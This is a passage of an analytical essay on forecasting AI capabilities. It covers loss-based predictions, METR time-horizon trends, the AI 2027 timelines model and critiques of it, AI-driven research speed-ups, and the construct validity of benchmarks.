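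The relation between loss and ability also depends on which held-out text researchers use to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better than models trained on the C4 dataset at the same loss when researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. A statement such as "models gain this ability at a loss of 0.8" is therefore ambiguous unless its author specifies the text used to measure loss.

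Lourie and colleagues note that both projects could share a bias they missed, and that their conclusion applies to current practice. Better measurement and fitting methods might make more tasks predictable, much as training neural networks was once unreliable but became routine.

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. An earlier study by David Owen found that compute predicted overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. The average improves smoothly but has no obvious practical meaning, and it is hard to use for forecasting the particular abilities that matter in practice, because these often improve unevenly.

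### Forecasts with scores and dates

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) nevertheless published forecasts for named tests and named dates. The forecasts were for agents, which are models that work through a task with tools such as a command line. The researchers compared six methods, all of which end with an S-shaped curve that converts some measure of a model into a benchmark score between 0 and 100%. The score changes quickly around 50% and slowly near either end.

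Two of the methods predict a model's score directly from its training compute or release date. The other four first predict an intermediate measure of general ability, then use it to predict the score. One such measure is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. Another is the first principal component of the model's benchmark scores, the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models.

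Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods on 38 models, which they split into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and tested it on the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives each method's typical error, in percentage points, on the best models of their time.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
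|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best forecasting approaches both start from the release date. This makes sense for leading models, because the release date also reflects better methods. The researchers used the approach based on Elo for their actual forecasts because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. The backtest is weak evidence about long-range forecasts because some of its test periods lasted only two months.

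They made two kinds of forecast for January 2026. The lower one assumed plain tools and no extra computation while the model works, and the higher one was based on the best publicly reported results.

| Benchmark | Lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; experts' baseline = 1) | 0.73 | None |

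SWE-bench Verified is the easiest of the three to check, because developers routinely announced their scores on it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports 74.9% for August 2025, and Anthropic announced 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The higher forecast was about 6 points above the second figure. This is a good result, because the error is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest. A forecast of no progress beyond 62%, which Pimpale and colleagues cite as the best public result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have been about 19 points too low.

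The lower forecast did badly against the same models. GPT-5 beat it by about 20 points five months before the forecast date, though it used long reasoning, which the forecast had left out. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make all their forecasts too cautious. The higher forecast, however, was too high. One possible reason is that they assumed a perfect agent would score 100%, while any faulty tasks in a benchmark would keep real scores below that.

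Some of their other forecasts had ranges so wide that they were unlikely to be wrong. For example, they expected agents to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

The forecasts show that people can name some abilities in advance and predict them fairly well. Pimpale and colleagues also cite a finding that a single component explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This weakens the worry that the tests measure nothing general, but it doesn't prove that the component is intelligence in the human sense, because larger models could be better at many unrelated things at once.

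The forecasts have a serious gap as evidence for the second premise, though, because they don't include loss. They would have been just as accurate if every gain had come from training after pretraining.

### Separating loss from later training

Ivanov tried to estimate how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models came with lower loss. For the 19 models whose losses he had calculated, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's capabilities index from its release date and its base model's loss. The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%) would have happened without any fall in loss, and the rest came with lower loss.

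That supports the premise, but not conclusively. A company that can afford to train a model to a very low loss can probably also afford better training afterwards, so some of the benefit the formula links to low loss might come from that later training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

Lower loss clearly isn't the only source of new abilities. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved models' abilities, by Epoch's index and other measures, while hardly changing their loss. But Kaplan also says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Both can be true, since a model with lower loss may gain more from later training, even if later training can achieve a lot without it.

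A cleaner test would take two base models that differ in loss, give them the same later training and reasoning time, and compare them on tasks chosen beforehand. Developers are well placed to run this experiment because they keep their old base models. If the model with the lower loss had no advantage, the premise would be doubtful.

### OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki forecast further abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. According to overfeed.news, he also wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

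AI systems had indeed settled several famous open problems by then. But Pachocki reported the connection after he knew both the loss and the results. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. A single model also can't show that 0.76 is the important number. A model at 0.80 might have found the same proofs with the same later training and enough time to reason, or the model at 0.76 might have found none with the training methods of 2023.

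Pachocki's statement about 0.68 to 0.70 is more useful, because he made it before anyone had announced a model with such a loss. A fall in loss from 0.76 to that range raises the typical probability of the correct token only from about 47% to 50 or 51%, but the differences multiply over a longer text. Compared with a model at 0.76, a model at 0.70 would give a typical 100-token passage about 400 times the probability, and a model at 0.68 about 3,000 times. A small drop in loss might therefore bring a noticeable change in ability. But predicting the exact wording of a passage is a different task from solving a problem, and no known formula converts performance on one into performance on the other.

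Because Pachocki doesn't name the capabilities, people could interpret the same result in opposite ways. Suppose OpenAI trains a model with a loss of 0.69 that is somewhat better than its predecessors at everything. Sceptics would say that nothing transformative had happened. Pachocki could reply that the improvement was transformative, or that later training had not yet brought out what the base model could do. If the model instead designed a successful drug, he could claim success even though he had not mentioned drugs. The drug might also have little to do with the lower loss, because a company can improve its later training while its loss falls.

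Pachocki has specified a range of losses and a text on which to measure them, OpenAI's private sample of code. To turn this into a test, he would also have to name the tasks, the score that counts as success, the amount of reasoning allowed, a deadline and a model for comparison. For example, he could list 50 unsolved research problems and predict that a model with a loss of 0.70 or less will solve at least ten of them within three months, while the model at 0.76, with the same later training and computing budget, will solve no more than two. These numbers are only illustrative. If both models solved ten, the new abilities would have come from something other than the fall in loss. If neither did, the range he specified would be wrong.

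His forecast about timing is even weaker. He writes that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he would not be wrong if it didn't come that year.

### How far the charge holds

The claim that some unspecified new ability will emerge as loss falls can't be falsified. But people can state the second premise in ways that could prove false, as OpenAI did for HumanEval. The formulas that Lourie and colleagues examined did fail on most of their tasks. Pachocki's window lies between these cases, with exact losses but abilities as open as those of the strong scaling hypothesis.

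A single failed prediction would not refute the premise, because the argument does not require lower loss to improve every ability. A sensible version would be statistical, and might predict that a given fall in loss, with later training held fixed, will raise scores on at least three quarters of a list of tasks. Researchers could then measure the true share and become more confident in the premise if it was 90%, or less confident if it was 40%.

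The larger difficulty is that the successful predictions all concerned tasks that models could already do to some extent. OpenAI could extrapolate success rates on HumanEval only for exercises that its smaller models sometimes solved, because a success rate of zero leaves no curve to extend. Pimpale and colleagues likewise fitted their curves to agents that were already fixing some of the bugs. Every present model may score zero on the abilities that would set AGI apart.

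The 20-step example suggests a way around this. If a forecaster could break such an ability into steps that smaller models perform with measurable accuracy, they might be able to predict the success rate for the whole task even while it was too low to observe. This works for arithmetic, where the steps are known. There is no agreed list of steps for founding a new field of science or running a company for ten years, so forecasters can name these abilities but can't yet calculate the loss at which a model would acquire them.

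## Whether a trend in abilities will continue

Forecasters can measure abilities directly and extend the trend, even if they can't calculate an ability from a model's loss. Many arguments for the third premise, that the improvement will continue for long enough, use this method. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

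### How METR measures a horizon

METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, to people and to AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the version of this test with 228 tasks, which include writing a function and training a classifier. METR times engineers on each task, typically collecting about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then tries the tasks, usually several times each, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.

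METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length, and a and b are constants. The constant b sets how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is always shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

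In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors corrected several misreadings of time horizons. A horizon of five hours means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people five hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours, because models usually finish much faster than people. Nor can people hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons are similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

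### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon grows exponentially, it follows the formula

H(t) = H0·2^(t/T)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and T is the doubling time. A one-hour horizon that doubles every 7 months reaches about 3.3 hours after a year. If it doubles every 4 months, it reaches 8 hours.

METR first estimated that models' time horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days, or 4.4 months, in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

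On METR's original trend, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Getting there from 27 hours takes another 2.6 doublings. Models would reach 167 hours in about September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in mid-2028 if each takes 7 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is less sensitive because an error that doubles every horizon moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, as it would if stronger engineers had attempted the harder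 tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

However, each doubling in task length may not be an equal step in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth between 2 and 30 minutes is poor evidence about growth on longer tasks.

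### Testing one trend against another

Suppose one forecaster thinks horizons double every 7 months and another thinks they double every 4. For the next 12 months, the first predicts 12/7 ≈ 1.7 doublings and the second predicts 12/4 = 3. Suppose METR then observes 3 doublings, with an error of half a doubling (one standard deviation).

The result exactly matches the faster trend's prediction and is 1.29 doublings above the slower trend's, or 2.57 times the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result is e^(2.57²/2), or about 27, times as probable under the faster trend as under the slower one. Someone who first thought the two trends equally likely should now give the faster one a 96% probability, and someone who first gave it 10% should now give it 75%.

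A later result would distinguish the trends much better, because the gap between their predictions keeps growing. After six months, a result exactly on the faster trend would favour it by only 2.3 to 1.

The odds depend just as much on the size of the error. METR's note gives the usual 95% range as a factor of about two in each direction, or a typical error of half a doubling. But for Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That is a typical error of about 0.9 doublings, which would reduce the odds from 27:1 to about 3:1.

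The range was so wide because METR had too few long tasks. METR (2026) then enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks of at least 8 hours, but the models soon caught up. A statistician who works with METR commented that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. METR had estimated the length of the others.

Headline figures are therefore a poor way to run the test. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and a year later the best figure was 27 hours, about 2.5 doublings above its own. That lies between the two predictions and would favour the faster trend by only about 2 to 1, even if the error were only half a doubling. The comparison is also crude because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. METR's usual method is better because it fits a line through the horizons of many models, so some of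 the errors cancel out.

A single new model can also make progress look faster than it is. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the horizon at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared soon afterwards with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the estimate literally, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she concluded that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. Extending the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have predicted well over 200 hours by November. METR reported 27 hours that month, close to Cotra's original median.

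### Curves that agree now and part later

The test above compares two trends that already differ, so it can't separate curves that agree on all the existing data and diverge only afterwards. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curve shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. All four fit about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve would reach two very different horizons at 50% success.

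| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (steady acceleration) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (growth levels off) | Almost never | Almost never |

The three growing curves give dates less than a year apart for reaching the one-month horizon, and more than two and a half years apart for the 125-year horizon. The saturating curve matters more for the third premise, because it never reaches the 125-year horizon but fits past horizons as well as the others do, so past horizons alone can't rule it out.

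A member of METR's staff replied that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favour steady or slightly accelerating growth. Refitting the curves with the older AI models included did not show which shape fit best, though none of the smooth curves fit an apparent bend in 2024 well. The same analysis included a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date was almost the same as the one assumed before fitting, so the data contained almost no information about it.

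### The AI 2027 timelines model

One of the most widely read forecasts of 2025 gave such a date. In April of that year, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group also published a model for forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

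One of the model's two methods extends METR's trend until the 80% horizon reaches a length that each forecaster chooses. Eli Lifland chose 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. The forecasters then divided most of their probability between two shapes of growth, both starting from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. On the exponential curve, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. These times add up to a finite total, however many doublings there are:

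4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0·(1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where 6.58 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. As t approaches 45, the bracket approaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite, whatever its starting value. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, derived this formula from the verbal description that the forecasters had given.

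The starting value hardly affects when the curve reaches very long horizons either. Starting from 15 minutes, the superexponential curve reaches ten working years after 37 months, compared with 73 months on the exponential curve. Starting from 15 seconds, the superexponential curve would take less than four months longer. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it less than eight months after Jurkovic's. So on this curve, the assumed 10% affects the date far more than today's abilities or the forecaster's view of how hard the job is.

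The two shapes can be told apart eventually. Suppose growth really follows the superexponential curve and the typical error is again half a doubling.

| Months since the start | Doublings, exponential | Doublings, superexponential | Odds for the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4 to 1 |
| 27 | 6.0 | 8.7 | About 2 million to 1 |

The data would barely help distinguish the two curves after 9 months, but would clearly do so after 27, when the horizon would be about 16 hours on one curve and 100 on the other. The curve that reaches an infinite horizon is therefore testable, but only once 60% of the time to that point has passed, and only if METR has enough tasks that take people weeks. The test also assumes that nobody adjusts the 4.5 months or the 10% in the meantime.

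### titotal's objections and the forecasters' replies

titotal, who works as a computational physicist, objected first to the 10%. The original model treated it as exactly known and did not explain why the forecasters had chosen it. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45, and at 15% it would do so after 30.

The main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. The forecasters admitted in their first write-up that such an AI could still have a finite horizon, because METR scores success in absolute terms, not relative to people, and people also fail more often as tasks get longer. titotal objected that an infinite horizon,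 taken literally, would mean completing a task that would take a person infinite time. The forecasters later defended the argument more firmly.

They also argued that doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends more on general skills for long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, than doubling it from 1 minute to 2. In their view, success is more closely linked across long tasks than across short ones, so progress should become more sudden as horizons lengthen. This is a plausible reason for later doublings to come faster, but neither argument implies that the acceleration began in 2025 or that it is 10% per doubling. In its note, METR accepts that the argument from infinite horizons is a good one, but says there is little data on how fast the acceleration would be. In a later version of the AI Futures Project's model, changing only this rate moves the predicted arrival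 of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed with this criticism and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog.

The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was 3 to 30%. The forecasters traced most of the mismatch to a bug in their code. Fixing the bug made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit worse. They acknowledged that they had been lucky, since they had not checked the fit before publishing.

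The model's second method was supposed to start from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, the research engineering benchmark. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the code never used it. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland said that the curve had informed those dates, but a reader of the write-up could easily have thought they were calculated from it.

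A widely shared graph showed a superexponential line through METR's data, and some of the project's members cited new models that landed near the line as weak support for their forecast. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post used the same graph against the forecast, because the line showed a time horizon of 4 hours for the end of 2025 and GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model had not produced the line, so neither comparison tests the model.

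Fixing the bug alone delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by about 9 months. The forecasters also made other changes, some prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, using the time-horizon method and Lifland's parameters. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500. They maintained that a flawed model is still better than intuition alone, and that they should have put more weight on superexponential growth.

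### From time horizons to coding uplift

By August 2026 members of the AI Futures Project still disagreed about which horizon would be enough to automate coding, and about whether any finite horizon would. In their forecasts they now gave the most weight to coding uplift instead, which is how many times as fast software engineers at AI companies work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

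Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 would double every 5 months, and that uplift would be 20 when AI could replace human coders. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

The end point is clearer than it was with time horizons, but the starting point is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the wait is about 13 months from an uplift of 4, 33 months from 1.2, and 44 months from 1.04. The doubling time is no more certain, because it also relies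 largely on employees' self-reports.

### What keeps the trend going

A curve fitted to dates leaves out the causes of growth. Horizons have lengthened because developers used more compute, found better methods, moved compute to the kinds of training that worked best, and more recently had help from AI. Each of these could slow down.

Five more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply the compute of the largest training runs by about 1,000. If prices stayed the same, a company that spends $500 million on such a run today would then have to spend $500 billion. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost, but unless their price per operation fell by three quarters every year, spending would still have to grow, and no company can increase its spending indefinitely.

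Shifting compute from one use to another has a firmer limit. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons began to grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, while developers were scaling up reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's compute, the developer can increase it up to 100-fold without buying more chips. But once it takes most of the compute, it can grow only as fast as total compute does. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026 is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, though the forecast also covers 2027.

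Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that tasks with less checkable answers might not have sped up as much. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did poorly on two such tasks in METR's new tests. METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't show a slower trend, since a model can be weak at a task and still be improving quickly, but they are a reason not to assume that the trend in checkable tasks holds for all tasks.

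AI's abilities on real work inside AI companies may be growing more slowly than METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that the horizon on real work, meaning the length of task that models complete with 80% success, was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An extrapolation of METR's trend gave 26.7 hours for the same period, more than 130 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict.

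Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, not from METR's measurements. METR's figure in November was at most 27 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon would be much shorter. Naam also discusses the objection that staff may give AI tasks that nobody could complete as stated. Even a fivefold correction would leave a gap of more than 25 times. If the horizon for real work doubles more slowly than METR's, a forecaster who extends METR's line will expect automation too early, even if the line continues perfectly.

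### Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI's own contribution to research could offset limits on the other inputs. It could even produce the superexponential growth assumed in the AI 2027 model, if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised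 them.

The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

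METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other non-AI factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The 80% figure is the weakest in the assessment because it depends on an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

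Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

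Both reports could be right. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then takes 73% as long as before, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the pace of research, especially at a company where experiments wait for computing capacity. Anthropic might also use AI more effectively, or have had more room to improve. But DeepMind's position soon became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

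The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. If the estimate of 1.7 is correct, this counts against the model about as strongly as a single result can. But the estimate is based on METR's guess of 80% and is at least as uncertain. If the true figure were 1.2 or 1.3, the model might not have failed.

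Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier because of this figure. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Kokotajlo, who had expected it earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their simpler extrapolations, which use trends in research judgement, in reported uplift and in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among runs of their full model that reached a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

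These methods are less independent than they look, because several use figures from Anthropic, and an error in those figures would shift their results in the same direction. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies or governments did, a missed date would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

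## Whether rising scores add up to general intelligence

A forecaster who extends the trend in time horizons still has to decide how long a horizon is enough for AGI. Even for a superhuman coder, a lower bar than AGI, the two AI 2027 forecasters chose thresholds of 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) and 10 years (Lifland). The table compares each threshold with the 27-hour horizon METR reported in November 2026, assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

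| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 3.2 | 12 months | 22 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |

At either pace, choosing Lifland's threshold instead of Jurkovic's triples the wait. METR's measurements can show how fast horizons double, but not how long a horizon is enough.

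These waits are only an illustration, because the forecasters set their thresholds at 80% success and the 27-hour horizon is for 50% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. The same ratio here would add 2.5 doublings, or 9 months at the faster pace. But the ratio depends on how the curve is fitted. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable modelling assumptions lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes were at their maximum, the ratio would shrink from 5.5 to 1.8, and the extra wait to 3 months.

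The forecasters were also very unsure of their thresholds. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), Lifland's 80% interval runs from tasks that take one month to tasks that take 1,200 years. At the faster pace, models starting from 27-hour tasks would reach the low end in 9 months and the high end in 5 years. Jurkovic's interval starts at 16 hours, which the best models have already passed at 50% success.

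Lifland's 10 years includes a large allowance for the difference between tests and jobs. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, timed against the best people, and he raised this 20-fold for METR's tests. Naam found a gap of similar size in company data when he compared the same models. METR-style horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from another index, so his ratios are rough, but they suggest that Lifland was right to make a large allowance.

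A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% success, it forecasts horizons of hours or days. Yet it gives a slightly below 30% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. On this view, a model could pass Lifland's 10-year horizon on one kind of task and still be unable to do the job.

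### What a score stands for

Psychologists have long faced this problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how the model would do with larger numbers.

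Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and just over half included any evidence of construct validity. The review does not cover the newer tests of agents, some of which are more realistic.

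Researchers can check a test's validity by comparing it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard requirements. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second requirement is hard to meet when models' scores on most tests rise together, because scores on a new "reasoning" test will then correlate with scores on the old ones even if it mostly measures knowledge. Checking whether a score predicts success outside the test is more informative.

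Even a valid score doesn't show how far a model is from AGI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same difference in temperature. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but ten extra points might reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one.

A low score can also mislead, because test software can lower it even when the model has the ability being tested. ARC is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles whose rules the solver must work out. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of cutting it off, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

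Tests for people also assume that someone who can answer hard questions can answer easy ones, and this assumption fails for models. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 prompts in groups of one question and three variations on it. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as a test of whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Models of that generation were solving research problems in mathematics, yet even the best one lost points on an exam that includes tasks such as counting the blocks in a picture.

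### Abilities that may be missing

Sceptics have proposed several abilities that AI systems might lack despite high scores. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, thinks the central one is learning quickly from little experience. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the level of top players. A professional needs 23 years, on a deliberately high estimate, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. Many human skills also leave few records to learn from, such as psychotherapy, where sessions are confidential.

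If Bouchard is right, models should stay weak wherever examples are scarce, however well they score elsewhere. A common reply is that the comparison leaves out most of people's "training", because they start with what evolution has built into their genes. Patel (2023) gives this reply in *Will scaling work?*, as part of an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic. Evolution may explain the difference, but that doesn't give models the missing data. A better reply is that AlphaStar is a poor guide to language models, which can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions.

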